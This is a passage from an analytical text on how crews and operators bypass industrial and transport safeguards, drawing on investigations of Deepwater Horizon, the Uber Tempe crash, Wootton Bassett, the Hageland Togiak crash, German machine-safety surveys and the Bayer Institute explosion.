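Standard procedure was to sound the general alarm by hand once two or more gas detectors had responded. This is the two-detector rule from the arithmetic above, except that a person applied it instead of a circuit. Several detectors responded and the bridge crew acknowledged their alarms, but no one sounded the general alarm until after the explosions had begun. When asked why, the officer on watch said that it "was a lot to take in."

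The Coast Guard suggested that the presence of BP and Transocean executives, whom the captain was showing around the bridge at the time, may also have contributed to the failure. The chief engineer later said he had heard the captain screaming at the same officer for sending a distress signal. If she was reluctant to raise the alarm, the people in the room may have had as much to do with it as earlier false alarms. No witness in the Coast Guard's account says she doubted the gas readings.

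Relying on a person to screen alarms can work well for isolated false alarms but badly in a real emergency. When a single detector goes off on a quiet night, someone has time to check a camera and call around. During a blowout, many detectors go off at once and phone calls come in too, so the officer who must sound the alarm has the least time to do it.

### Did the inhibition change the outcome?

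Silencing the alarms did not cause the blowout. The Coast Guard and the US offshore drilling regulator, BOEMRE, divided the official inquiry between them (BOEMRE, 2011). The Coast Guard's volume covers what happened after oil and gas reached the rig, when the alarms could only help people escape or stop the gas from igniting.

WBUR reported Williams's view that a fully working system would probably have sounded an alarm before the explosion. This is plausible, since gas readings reached the bridge before the explosion. It is less clear whom an earlier general alarm would have saved, but it was most likely to help the six of the eleven dead who were in the mud pump room and the shaker house. Of the other five, four were last seen on the drill floor, where the crew already knew about the blowout, and one on the crane deck.

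The senior officer on the bridge never phoned the four people in the mud pump room because he did not know anyone was working there. Another department kept the log of repair jobs. The Coast Guard believed he probably would have phoned if he had known. A general alarm warns people even when the bridge does not know where they are, which is the best argument against making it depend on one person's judgement.

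An automatic alarm might have saved some of those six people, but the evidence does not show that it would have. They would have had very little time to stop work and get clear, since the Coast Guard puts the jolt, the first alarms and both explosions at around 21:50. Their emergency stations were also not necessarily safer. One crane operator went to his, in the galley, and found that it had collapsed.

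The running engines may have mattered more than the general alarm. Gas detectors in the engine rooms' air intakes sent alarms to the bridge, but the designers had not set them to stop the engines or shut out the air automatically. The officer on watch could have stopped the engines from the bridge, but nobody had trained her to do so, and she knew of no procedure for it. The Coast Guard thought an immediate shutdown might have prevented or delayed the explosion in the engine area.

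The engine shutdown was left to a person because a false gas alarm that stopped the engines could itself have caused an accident. The rig had no anchors and used its engines to stay above the well, so without them it could have drifted and damaged the pipe connecting the two. The forum poster remembered the engine shutdowns working automatically and had set them off while servicing the sprinklers, but something other than gas may have triggered those. By the Coast Guard's account, the rig had no automatic engine shutdown on gas, so inhibiting the general alarm did not remove one.

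### "In bypass for five years"

Williams also described a bypassed trip on a control panel in the drill shack. The panel controlled the blowout preventer, a stack of valves on the seabed that can seal the well. Ordinary electrical equipment can ignite gas, so clean air kept the pressure inside the panel higher than outside to keep gas out. If the panel lost pressure, for example because somebody opened its doors, the trip cut the power, and the crew had to clear the fault and restart the panel.

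The crew had permanently bypassed the trip to avoid these shutdowns. A colleague had told the witness that it had "been in bypass for five years" and that the same trips were bypassed on every other rig in the fleet. This testimony is second-hand, and the claim about the fleet in particular would need other evidence.

The trip measured air pressure, not gas, and an open door is harmless on an ordinary day, so almost every shutdown must have looked needless to the crew. The trip was also open to a real objection, because it could have switched off the drillers' well controls during a blowout, although the bridge had a second panel.

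A similar protection seems to have worked. A pressurised cabin beside the drill floor was designed to lose power if gas got in. A contractor who analysed the drilling fluid there testified that he smelled gas and then his lights and screens went out.

The bypassed panel could have ignited the gas only if the shack had first lost its air pressure, perhaps because people kept going in and out during the emergency. The Coast Guard considered this possible but could not identify the source of ignition, and it listed many other candidates, including badly maintained electrical equipment, the engines and static electricity. In its executive summary, it nevertheless lists the bypassing of gas alarms and shutdowns among the failings that made the disaster harder to prevent or limit. That is a fair judgement of how Transocean ran the rig, but the evidence does not show that the bypassing contributed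 to the 11 deaths.

### A delay built in by designers

On the Deepwater Horizon, people on board silenced the alarms. Engineers can do something similar in software, before anyone sits down at the controls.

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. According to a preliminary federal report two months later, Uber had disabled the emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car, and Uber's own system did not brake in emergencies either, to avoid "erratic vehicle behavior" (Los Angeles Times, 2018). The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, distinguished between these two decisions, which were made for different reasons, in its final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

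The car switched off Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking whenever Uber's system was driving. The reasons given were that Volvo's and Uber's radars used the same frequencies and could have interfered with each other, and that the brakes had no rule for which command to follow if both systems sent one. False alarms were not given as a reason.

Uber's own system could brake, but its designers worried that it would brake violently for hazards that were not there. They added a one-second delay, called "action suppression", for cases where avoiding a crash required very hard or very sudden braking. During the delay, the system checked the hazard or the human operator took over, but the system did not alert the operator that it was waiting. If the crash was still avoidable after that second, the system braked as hard as its limits allowed. If a crash was unavoidable, it sounded an alert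 and slowed down gradually.

| Seconds before impact | What Uber's system did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detected Herzberg and classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switched several times between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | Classified her as a bicycle, but not in the car's path |
| 1.5 | Classified her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and planned to steer round her |
| 1.2 | Classified her as a bicycle in the car's path, too late to steer round, and began the one-second delay |
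| 0.2 | Ended the delay, sounded the alert and planned a gradual slowdown |

Each time the system reclassified her, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it never determined that she was crossing the road. It also wasn't designed to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Most of the available time had passed before the delay began.

A rough calculation from the recorded speeds shows the effect of the one-second delay. With 1.2 seconds left, the car was about 22 metres away and doing 43 mph. If it had immediately braked at the system's maximum of 7 metres per second squared, it would have hit her at about 17 mph instead of 39. But the designers had also limited how quickly the braking could build up, and within that limit the car would still have hit her at 30 to 35 mph. Removing the delay alone would probably not have saved her. The limits on braking, which were partly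 there to keep the car's movements smooth, mattered at least as much as the delay.

Volvo's disabled system would probably have done much better. Volvo simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements. With automatic braking, the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in the result and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but a British research centre got a broadly similar result when it tested the same model of car on a track with a moving dummy. The car either missed the dummy or hit it at a much lower speed.

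The NTSB accepted that a short delay could be reasonable in an experimental system that was bound to make mistakes. Needless braking is also dangerous. In the 18 months before the crash, Uber's self-driving test cars had been in 37 other crashes and incidents, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The NTSB did not say in its report whether false alarms caused any of these. It objected that Uber had removed one protection after another without replacing what they did.

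Both decisions left the operator as the remaining safeguard. She was streaming a video on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and up again one second before it. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and could probably have avoided the crash.

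The investigators treated the Uber operator's inattention as predictable. People are bad at watching for the rare failures of a machine that usually works, and they get worse as the machine improves. Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times. Five months before the crash, the company had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. It filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. The operator in Tempe got her first alarm 0.2 seconds before the impact, unlike the officer on the Deepwater Horizon, who had more alarms than she could handle.

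When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it had moved its radar to a different frequency so that Volvo's warning and braking systems could stay on while Uber's own system drove. The company also phased out the one-second delay and let the car brake hard even when braking could only make a crash less severe.

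## Bypasses that last longer or disable more than intended

Most bypasses stay in place until somebody remembers to restore the safeguard, unlike Uber's one-second delay in Tempe, which ended automatically. A bypass can also disable more than intended, because safeguards often share parts.

### Duration and reach

The duration of a bypass is how long the safeguard stays off. The most important distinction is whether the bypass ends automatically or stays in place until someone removes it. The reach of a bypass is everything it disables, including safeguards the person did not mean to disable.

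If the toolsetter's key on the power press did not spring back, a bypass would last until the toolsetter turned it back, and a toolsetter interrupted by a phone call could leave the gate unprotected for the rest of the shift. If the gate switch and the light curtain both stop the press through the same relay, a fitter who wires around the relay to get past a faulty gate switch also disables the curtain. The fitter may not find out until someone reaches through the curtain and the tools keep closing.

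The longer a bypass lasts, the more each additional disabled safeguard adds to the risk. Suppose a bypass disables three safeguards, each of which is needed in a dangerous situation once a year on average. If the bypass lasts a day, the chance that at least one of them will be needed during that time is about 3 in 365, or 1 in 122. If it lasts a month, the chance is more than 1 in 5.

This calculation assumes that the danger is unrelated to the bypass. That is sometimes too optimistic, because operating a bypass takes attention away from other tasks, as it did on a steam train in Wiltshire in 2015.

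### A valve shared by two safeguards

On 7 March 2015 the steam locomotive Tangmere, built in 1947, was hauling a 13-coach charter train from Bristol towards Southend. The fullest account of what happened is the final report by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB), *Signal passed at danger on approach to Wootton Bassett Junction, Wiltshire* (2016).

Tangmere had two modern safeguards. The Automatic Warning System (AWS) sounds a horn in the cab as the train approaches a signal that requires it to slow down or stop, and before some speed restrictions. On this locomotive the driver had 2.7 seconds to press a button in response, or the system would apply the brakes. The Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS) separately applies the brakes if a train passes a red signal or approaches one too fast. After either system applies the brakes, the driver must let the train stop and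 then call the signaller.

Both systems worked the brakes through the same valve. Opening a tap called the AWS isolating cock, behind the driver's seat near the floor, locked that valve so that neither system could apply the brakes. The cock was there for situations such as an AWS fault or another engine towing the locomotive. If someone opened it and did nothing else, the horn and displays carried on as usual, and the displays did not show that the two systems could no longer apply the brakes.

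At about 17:24 the train was doing 59 mph and approaching a yellow signal, which meant that the next signal, two kilometres further on, was red. Just before the yellow signal, the horn sounded to warn of a temporary speed limit of 85 mph. This train was already limited to 75 mph, but the driver still had to acknowledge the warning. He had his head out of the side window because exhaust and condensation were obscuring the windscreen. He took 4.1 seconds to press the button, and by then the brakes were coming on.

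The driver knew that a steam train takes a while to get moving again and that stopping would probably delay other trains. He indicated to the fireman that AWS had applied the brakes, expecting him to open the cock. The fireman crossed the cab and did so. By then the brakes had been on for about 12 seconds and had slowed the train by 8 mph.

During those 12 seconds the horn sounded again, this time for the yellow signal. The driver acknowledged it within half a second, but he thought there had been only one warning, for the speed limit. Track staff had put the speed limit's warning board in the wrong place, close to the signal, which may have added to the confusion. He was focused on getting the brakes released and passed the yellow signal without seeing it.

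TPWS had two speed sensors on the approach to the red signal. The train passed the first at about 52 mph, below its limit of 65. It passed the second, about 350 metres before the signal, at 53 mph, above its limit of 45. TPWS correctly triggered a brake demand, but the open cock blocked it. The driver then saw the red signal and braked, no more than about 230 metres before it.

The steam train stopped across the junction, and nobody was hurt. RAIB measured the distance past the red signal as about 550 metres, while ORR, Britain's rail regulator, gave it as almost 700 metres. A passenger train from Swansea had cleared the junction 44 seconds before the steam train passed the signal.

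### What a working TPWS would have done

RAIB concluded that a working TPWS would have removed the possibility of a collision with the Swansea train, though the steam train would still have blocked other tracks. From where the driver braked, the steam train needed up to 770 metres to stop. If it had started braking at the second sensor, 350 metres before the signal, it would have stopped about 420 metres past the signal. The line used by the Swansea train was about 470 metres past the signal.

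The margin of about 50 metres is small, and the investigators had to estimate the braking from other data because the recorder channel for the vacuum brakes was broken. They also calculated that, even with TPWS working, a train that passed the second sensor at 55 mph with brakes that only just met the standard would have ended up across the Swansea train's line. The system the crew disabled did provide protection, but less than it would have on a modern train.

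The bypass also lasted longer than it needed to, because the unwanted brake demand expired after 59 seconds, a few seconds before the train reached the first sensor. RAIB's *Dangerous occurrence at Wootton Bassett junction*, an earlier update on the investigation, puts the two sensors about 390 metres apart, which is 16 or 17 seconds at that speed. The crew had roughly 20 seconds in which closing the cock would have restored TPWS in time. The fireman was busy with the fire and closed the cock only after the train had stopped, while the driver was on the radio to the signaller.

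### What the crew knew, and what others did

According to witnesses, neither the driver nor the fireman fully understood that opening the cock also disabled TPWS. Both men had an interest in this being believed, but it is plausible because the cock was named after AWS alone, and a separate switch isolated TPWS and left AWS working. Someone who knew about that switch could easily have assumed that the cock also affected only one system.

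ORR describes the driver's conduct more severely. In its summary of the prosecution, it says he directed a colleague to turn off TPWS, and it faults the company for failing to prevent "intentional misuse" of the equipment. No one disputes that he wanted the cock open or that the rules forbade it. In his last rules test, he had correctly answered questions about what to do after an AWS brake application. It is less clear that he meant to give up his protection at red signals.

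The driver and the operator, West Coast Railways, pleaded guilty to health and safety offences. In June 2016 Swindon Crown Court fined the company £200,000 and ordered it to pay £64,000 in costs. The driver received a four-month prison sentence, suspended for 18 months.

Other crews had also used the cock this way. One had opened it twice earlier that day, in a depot in Bristol. Some witnesses thought crews used it this way on almost every journey, others thought it happened two or three times in several years, and some denied that it was accepted practice. RAIB also obtained data from three other days when Tangmere had run on the main line, and found that crews had bypassed AWS braking on two of them. Three days is a small sample, and the company could not explain why it had downloaded data for those days. From all the evidence, RAIB concluded that the bypass had "almost certainly" become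 accepted practice among some of the locomotive's crews.

One reason was that the AWS horn on Tangmere was hard to hear. Its warnings were genuine, unlike nuisance alarms, but drivers sometimes missed them until the brakes came on. The horn produced 90 to 95 decibels, and investigators measured 89 to 91 decibels of background noise in the cab of a similar locomotive during acceleration. Industry guidance recommended that alarms be at least 15 decibels louder than the background, so the horn needed to reach about 105, but the railway's own standard capped it at 95. The restorers had added a flashing orange light but mounted it on the cab roof, where a driver leaning out of the window could not see it.

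The cock was also supposed to have a plastic seal, which would not stop anyone from opening it but would show that someone had. The examiner who checked the locomotive before the trip said that he had fitted a numbered seal, and later said that he had found two broken ones in the cab. The fireman said there was no seal when he opened the cock. Nobody had written down the numbers, so the investigators could not tell which account was right. Most crew members who knew Tangmere had never seen a seal on the cock. One witness explained that staff often had to break the seal when another engine was going to tow the locomotive. A broken seal therefore proved little without a record of who had broken it and why.

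The train's data recorder should have provided a second check, since one of its channels monitored the cock, but that channel had not worked for more than ten months. RAIB found the bypasses using the other channels, but the company did not routinely look at recorder data.

Seven months after Wootton Bassett, a fireman on another West Coast Railways locomotive bypassed TPWS near Doncaster. TPWS had stopped the train, which was carrying no passengers, and the driver was reporting this to the signaller with his back to the controls. The fireman switched the safety unit off and on again, which cleared the brake demand, then released the brakes and set the train moving. The driver noticed the movement and stopped the train at once. The fireman later said he had wanted to save time.

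That bypass was very short, since both systems were working again after the restart. It was still dangerous, because the brake demand was meant to hold the train until the signaller gave permission to move. In response, ORR banned the company from running steam trains until their locomotives had an effective way to prevent such interference.

### Terrain alerts that sound during legal flight

Small commercial planes in Alaska often fly low to stay beneath the clouds. Many have a terrain awareness and warning system, which compares the plane's position with a stored map of the ground. If the plane gets too close to terrain, the system gives a spoken caution, followed by a "pull up" warning. According to NTSB's *Collision with Terrain, Hageland Aviation Services, Inc., dba Ravn Connect Flight 3153* (2018), the type of system in these planes gave alerts below 700 feet above the ground when away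 from airports, although pilots flying by sight in daylight could legally go down to 500 feet.

A pilot cruising legally at 600 feet, with a clear view of the ground, could therefore hear warnings almost constantly. The system had an inhibit switch that silenced all warnings. The manufacturer intended it for landing at airports missing from the system's database, but pilots at Hageland Aviation, a commuter airline with about 55,000 flights a year, also routinely used it when cruising at low altitude. Hageland had no written policy on the switch and allowed the practice.

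The switch stayed on until a pilot pressed it again. It also silenced every alert, including those for a mountain straight ahead, when the pilot wanted to stop only the alerts about the ground below.

On 25 June 2015 a sightseeing plane operated by Promech Air flew into terrain near Ketchikan. The NTSB lists this among several fatal crashes in Alaska in which pilots had inhibited their terrain alerts during normal operations. The others were at Aleknagik in 2010, Saint Mary's in 2013 (a Hageland plane) and Juneau in July 2015. The list shows that pilots at more than one company were flying without this protection, but not how much inhibiting the alerts adds to the risk.

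### The crash near Togiak

On 2 October 2016 a Hageland Cessna left the village of Quinhagak for Togiak with two pilots and one passenger. It cruised at about 1,000 feet above sea level, 500 to 700 feet above the ground. It climbed during the last four minutes of the flight and hit a mountain ridge at about 2,300 feet. All three people died.

The plane had no cockpit voice recorder or flight data recorder, and regulations did not require them. The crash also destroyed the memory chip that would have shown whether the alerts were on. The investigators had to infer much of what happened.

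| Question | NTSB's answer | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Did the crew fly into cloud? | Likely | Weather data, and a second Hageland crew on the same route who turned aside to avoid cloud |
| Had the crew inhibited the alerts? | Likely, for most or all of the flight | Hageland's usual practice, and a simulation in which alerts sounded almost continuously |
| Were the alerts still off at impact? | Unknown | The switch was in the "alerts on" position, but the crash could have moved it |
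| Would alerts have come in time? | Yes, on the assumed flight path | In the simulation, cautions began 46 seconds before impact and "pull up" warnings 36 seconds before |

The simulation relies on an estimated path, because a tracking device recorded the plane's position only every six minutes and the last record was about four minutes before the crash. The second Hageland crew, who took off two minutes later and flew at a similar height, confirmed that they had inhibited their own alerts. Their account is good evidence of normal practice at the company, but indirect evidence about the crew who died.

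The NTSB could not explain why the pilots failed to react in time if the alerts were on. A mark on one instrument suggests that the plane was climbing steeply when it hit, which would fit a crew who saw the ridge at the last moment better than a crew with half a minute's warning. However, the wreckage was too badly damaged to establish the plane's angle.

The investigators found no sign that managers or the schedule had pushed the captain to continue. Going around the cloud, as the second crew did, would have added less than five minutes. The pressure to use the inhibit switch came from the irritating noise of the alerts.

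The NTSB found that the probable cause was the crew's decision to continue into worsening visibility and their failure to escape once in cloud. Its list of contributing factors included Hageland's routine use of the switch and the company's poor guidance on turning the alerts back on.

### Forgetting to restore a safeguard

Hageland's chief pilot defended the practice at a public hearing, saying that pilots could inhibit the alerts only when they could see for themselves that they would not hit anything. That is a sensible condition for starting the bypass, but visibility can fade gradually, and the alerts stay inhibited when it does. Without the automatic restoration that the IAEA recommends for reactors, a pilot had to notice that the reason for the bypass had gone and then remember to turn the alerts back on.

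Psychologists call remembering to do something later "prospective memory". It differs from answering a question from memory because nobody prompts the person, who has to form an intention, retain it through other tasks and recall it at the right moment. The NTSB summarises research showing that pilots forget such actions because of multitasking, distraction, interruptions or a lack of cues, or because they never clearly formed the intention.

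Most of these apply to a pilot flying towards cloud. Worsening weather adds work, as the pilot has to judge distances, look for a way round and perhaps talk on the radio. The intention to "turn the alerts back on if it gets murky" also isn't tied to a definite moment.

The research also suggests a partial solution, since people forget an action much less often when it is part of a fixed, well-practised routine. Hageland had no such routine for restoring alerts, and its pilots made up their own. One senior pilot restored the alerts when she ran through the descent checklist, which did not mention them. She advised others to keep a hand by the switch until they were past the terrain and to restore the alerts before taking the hand away. Another pilot, after inhibiting alerts to land at an airport missing from the database, waited until he was on the ground to restore them. The safety pilot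 on the second Togiak flight could not recall when her crew had turned the alerts back on.

Keeping a hand by the switch is the best of these habits because the pilot's posture is the reminder. It works for a brief bypass near one hill, but a pilot can't fly that way for half an hour.

The plane had its own reminder, a white lamp that stayed lit while the alerts were off. The chief pilot called it "very, very difficult to ignore". But a lamp that is on for most of a low flight looks the same in clear air as it does at the edge of a cloud, so a pilot who looks at it can see that the alerts are off but not when to restore them.

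Even a low rate of forgetting adds up across an airline. If Hageland's pilots used the switch on one flight in ten and forgot to restore the alerts one time in 100, the alerts would be off by mistake on 55 of the airline's 55,000 flights a year. The real rates are unknown, and so is whether the crew near Togiak forgot to restore the alerts or left them off on purpose.

### Changing the threshold, the switch or the routine

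In May 2017, after investigating the Ketchikan crash, the NTSB asked the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to find ways of reducing nuisance alerts on low flights without losing the protection. The NTSB repeated this request in its Togiak report in April 2018, and asked the FAA to work with airlines on procedures for when to test, inhibit and restore the alerts. It also asked for a change to the equipment standard so that alerts would not stay inhibited indefinitely if a pilot forgot to restore them.

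The FAA had meanwhile revised the standard for new models of the equipment made from 31 August 2017 onwards. These were to start alerting at 500 feet instead of 700, which removed the formal conflict with the legal minimum. But a pilot flying at exactly 500 feet would still set off an alert by dipping slightly or crossing a small rise. The revision also did not help planes with older equipment.

Hageland could have avoided most of the alerts by requiring its pilots to fly higher. The chief pilot objected that cloud often made this impossible, that there was nothing "inherently unsafe" about flying at 500 feet, and that hundreds of other operators had the same minimum. She argued that changing one company's rule would not fix an industry-wide mismatch between that minimum and the alert threshold. She was right about the mismatch, but the NTSB pointed out that Hageland could control how low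 its own planes flew, even though it could not change the threshold.

After the crash, Hageland began asking pilots to report each time they inhibited the alerts, and received hundreds of reports. It also changed its approach and landing checklist so that pilots would make sure the alerts were on. The research supports a fixed routine like this, but pilots run the checklist late in the flight. The Togiak crew hit the ridge about ten nautical miles from the airport, perhaps before they would have reached that checklist.

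## Bypassing as normal working practice

After the Togiak crash, Hageland's pilots sent the company hundreds of reports of inhibited terrain alerts. Those flights had landed safely, so no accident investigator would have examined them. The great majority of bypasses are probably uneventful, like these.

### Why accident reports cannot give a rate

The rate of bypassing is the number of bypassed machines divided by the total number of machines. Investigators see only the machines that have hurt somebody, so they can work out only the share of accidents that involved a bypass. That share depends on both how common bypassing is and how dangerous it is.

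Suppose an industry has 1,000 presses, and a press with working safeguards has a 1% chance of injuring somebody in a given year. Two very different situations would then look the same in the accident reports:

| | Bypassing is common and fairly dangerous | Bypassing is rare and very dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Bypassed presses | 270 | 70 |
| Yearly chance of an accident on each | 2% | 10% |
| Accidents on bypassed presses | 5.4 | 7 |
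| Accidents on other presses | 7.3 | 9.3 |
| Share of accidents that involve a bypass | 43% | 43% |

To tell the two apart, somebody would have to count the bypassed presses that had hurt nobody.

Germany's statutory insurers recorded more than 400,000 accidents between 1998 and 2004 on machines that were apparently in proper working order, according to a 2006 press release published by DGUV. These made up about 60% of all accidents on stationary industrial machines. Bypassed safeguards could explain some of them, as could a slip of the hand or a danger that no safeguard covered, but the statistics did not show which accidents involved a bypass. The number of accidents prompted the insurers to study bypassing directly.

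Accident reports can also make a broken rule look more important than it was. In *Risk management in a dynamic society*, Rasmussen (1997) drew on decades of research into industrial risk at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory to argue that workers practically never follow rules to the letter, because the people who write instructions cannot foresee every local condition and often consider one task at a time. After an accident it is therefore easy to find someone who broke a rule by doing what everyone normally did. To judge whether the breach mattered, an investigator has to find out how often people broke the same rule on days when nothing went wrong. Britain's rail investigators tried this after Wootton Bassett, but they had data from only three other days.

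### What German safety specialists estimate

Two German surveys come closest to measuring how often machine safeguards are bypassed. Apfeld and colleagues studied metalworking companies in 2006, and three members of the team, Lüken, Paridon and Windemuth, give the average estimates in *Bypassing and Defeating Protective Devices of Machines* (2006). DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* (2024) presents the second survey.

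| | 2006 study | Survey of 2020 to 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Responses | 940 | 839 |
| Who answered | Inspectors and safety specialists at the insurers' training centres | Volunteers reached through trade fairs, seminars, journals and social media |
| Industries | Metalworking | All sectors |
| What they estimated | Share of safeguards | Share of machines |
| Permanently bypassed | 14% | 10% |
| Temporarily bypassed | 23% | 17.2% |
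| Total | 37% | 27.2% |

One total is a share of safeguards and the other is a share of machines, so they don't show that bypassing fell by about a quarter. A machine counts as affected if workers bypass any one of its safeguards. If 100 machines have four safeguards each, and workers bypass a single safeguard on 27 of the machines, then 27% of the machines are affected but less than 7% of the safeguards. The insurers themselves confused the two measures in a 2006 press release, which gave the 37% as a share of machines.

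The mix of industries also changed. In the later survey, respondents from the wood and metal sector estimated that 39.6% of machines were affected. Estimates were lower in energy, textiles, electrical goods and media (23.6%) and in raw materials and chemicals (22.4%). Wood and metal is the closest match for the 2006 study, and its figure is slightly higher than 37%. The trend is uncertain, however, because 57.3% of respondents across all sectors thought that bypassing had become less common over the previous ten years, while 18.5% thought it had become more common.

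The estimated level of bypassing is also uncertain. Nearly 70% of the later respondents were safety professionals, who mostly do not run the machines. People who had encountered bypassing were probably more likely to answer a questionnaire about it, which would raise the estimate. Workers may also hide bypasses from safety staff, which would lower it. Nobody knows which effect is larger, and recruiting more volunteers in the same way would not remove either. The answers also varied widely, so 27.2% does not describe a typical workplace. The surveys are good evidence that bypassing is common in German industry, but they cannot show whether the true share is nearer 15% or 40%.

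These figures are more useful for comparing one kind of work with another. When DGUV asked which tasks people most often bypass safeguards for, 63.3% of respondents named fault-finding, 52.1% setting up and adjustment, and 51.1% repair. In all three, workers often need to watch the moving parts closely and move them precisely, which is difficult when opening a guard stops the machine. In the 2006 study, setting up received 372 mentions, compared with 143 for automatic operation. The bypasses that inspectors examined for that study also showed that some machines had special operating modes that nobody could use without a bypass.

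Bypassing also varies with the type of safeguard. In the later survey, 45.4% of respondents said that workers frequently or permanently bypassed movable guards, such as the gate on the press. Only 14.9% said the same of devices such as light curtains, which get in the way less.

The project leader of the 2006 study said that the great majority of the bypassed machines were recently built and carried the CE mark, by which a manufacturer declares that a product meets European requirements. Old machinery therefore does not explain the problem. Some suppliers explained how to bypass a safeguard and provided the tools. In the later survey, 21.3% of respondents had seen a manufacturer's own staff bypass safeguards while installing or servicing a machine. Some machines had arrived with the substitute parts for defeating a guard switch.

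### Where managers know

About half of the respondents in the later survey (50.7%) said that a manager had known about a bypass in a company they worked for or supervised. Only 16.9% gave a clear no. DGUV compared the two groups:

| | Managers tolerated bypassing | Managers did not |
|---|---|---|
| Machines with a bypassed safeguard | 33% | 22.9% |
| Machines with a permanently bypassed safeguard | 10.9% | 5.7% |
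| Respondents who reported an accident caused by a bypass | 36.8% | 17.9% |

DGUV concludes that managers have a huge influence on bypassing. That may well be true, but the way DGUV sorted the companies could produce part of the difference. Managers at a company with many bypassed machines have more chances to notice one. An outside adviser who looks after 20 companies is also more likely than someone who looks after one to have come across both an accident and a manager who knew about bypassing.

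Company size may also contribute. Respondents from companies with fewer than 50 employees put the share of affected machines at 37.1%, compared with 23.1% in large companies. Managers in the small companies were more likely to know about bypasses, perhaps because they spend more time on the shop floor.

Even where managers did not tolerate bypassing, respondents thought it affected more than a fifth of machines. If they were roughly right, much of the bypassing must have other causes, probably in the machines and the tasks.

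### The heater that could not satisfy the interlock

Operators at a Bayer CropScience plant in Institute, West Virginia, which made the insecticide methomyl, had been bypassing an interlock because a heater was too weak. On 28 August 2008, a vessel at the plant called the residue treater burst and killed two workers. The main account is the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Pesticide Chemical Runaway Reaction Pressure Vessel Explosion* (2011), the final report of the federal investigation.

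The residue treater destroyed leftover methomyl in waste solvent so the plant could burn the solvent as boiler fuel. Methomyl breaks down when hot, giving off heat and gas. Operators were supposed to fill about a third of the vessel with clean solvent, heat it to 135 °C and only then feed in the waste. The methomyl would then break down soon after it arrived, and its concentration would stay below about 0.5%. In a cooler vessel, methomyl could accumulate and later break down all at once. One interlock therefore kept the feed valve shut until the vessel was hot enough, and another kept it shut until the liquid was circulating.

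The designers originally specified a minimum of 85 °C. This proved too low to destroy enough methomyl, so engineers raised it to 135 °C and added a heater. More than one operator told the investigators that the heater reached only about 130 °C. Some operators therefore bypassed the temperature interlock, opened the feed valve by hand when the solvent was five to ten degrees too cool, and let the heat from the first methomyl warm it the rest of the way. This worked because the vessel already contained plenty of hot solvent.

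The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (CSB) has given conflicting accounts of whether Bayer managers knew that operators bypassed the interlock. In testimony to Congress summarised by the CSB (2009), its chairman said the practice was "longstanding and was known to Bayer managers and engineers". The final report instead describes managers as too remote from the process to be aware of the practice. Yet in the press release for that report, *CSB Issues Report on 2008 Bayer CropScience Explosion* (2011), the CSB's investigations manager said that operators had bypassed the interlock before "with managers' knowledge".

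These statements may refer to different levels of management. According to the final report, supervisors at the plant commonly left their passwords logged in to let operators bypass troublesome safety systems during start-up. It is therefore hard to believe that nobody in authority knew. However, the specialists who analysed the unit's hazards in 2005 apparently did not know about the weak heater and assumed that the interlocks would always be on. In a later note, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2017) records that it recommended that Bayer's hazard analyses specifically examine deliberate bypassing.

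### A hurried start with a new control system

The August start-up was the first since Bayer had replaced the methomyl unit's control system. Managers thought operators did not need full training because they already used the new system on a neighbouring unit. But methomyl was harder to make, and some readings now appeared in unfamiliar units of measurement. "When we first started this process we were pretty much guessing," one operator told the investigators. Bypassing a safety interlock in the new system required a password that operators did not have, but a supervisor's login was still active. The programmers had also left the circulation interlock bypassed.

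Managers had set no deadline for the restart, but the plant's stock of methomyl was shrinking while worldwide demand for Larvin, the pesticide the plant made from methomyl, was rising. Faults during the start-up were also using up solvent, so the crew needed the solvent recovery system, which included the residue treater, as soon as possible. Many staff were working 60 to 70 hours a week, but the agency could not determine whether tiredness affected their decisions.

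Between 2004 and 2007 Bayer had removed the supervisors who directed each shift, and the operators' self-directed team itself decided to start before all the equipment was ready. The evidence of operational pressure is stronger here than for the Chernobyl test, although in both cases nobody seems to have ordered the crew to hurry.

A missing valve and a broken one upset the solvent mixture, so the methomyl stayed dissolved instead of forming crystals. When the crew opened a centrifuge and found no crystals, they concluded that the unit had not yet made any methomyl. Laboratory results showed that it had, but the crew did not review them. The waste going to the residue treater contained up to 40% methomyl, nearly twice the usual maximum.

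| Time on 28 August | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 04:00 | An operator opened the feed valve by hand. The vessel was nearly empty and unheated. |
| 06:00 | The shifts changed, and the night crew did not mention that the feed had started. |
| 18:14 | A colleague started the circulation pump. The vessel was about 30% full, at 60 to 65 °C. |
| 18:38 | The temperature began to rise steadily, and the operator thought the heater was working. |
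| 22:21 | Circulation stopped. Within three minutes the liquid was at 141 °C and heating up fast. |
| 22:25 | A high-pressure alarm sounded. The operator sent two colleagues to check for a blocked vent. |
| 22:33 | The vessel burst. |

The heat came from the methomyl and another chemical in the waste as they broke down, not from the heater, whose steam valve was closed. The operator suspected the vent because deposits had often blocked it before. One of the two people sent to check it died at the scene, and the other died 41 days later. The vessel, which weighed more than two and a half tonnes, tore into the production unit. A tank about 20 metres away in another direction held methyl isocyanate, the chemical that killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984.

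Operators had originally bypassed the interlock to make up for a shortfall of five to ten degrees. But the bypass let them open the valve at any temperature, and this time the liquid was still about 70 degrees too cool 14 hours after the feed began. A working interlock would have kept the valve shut, and the crew would presumably have found the closed steam valve when the vessel failed to warm up. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board considered the temperature and circulation interlocks the most important protection against what happened. The waste was also far too concentrated, so even a properly heated vessel would have been under unusual strain.

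### Three explanations of routine rule-breaking

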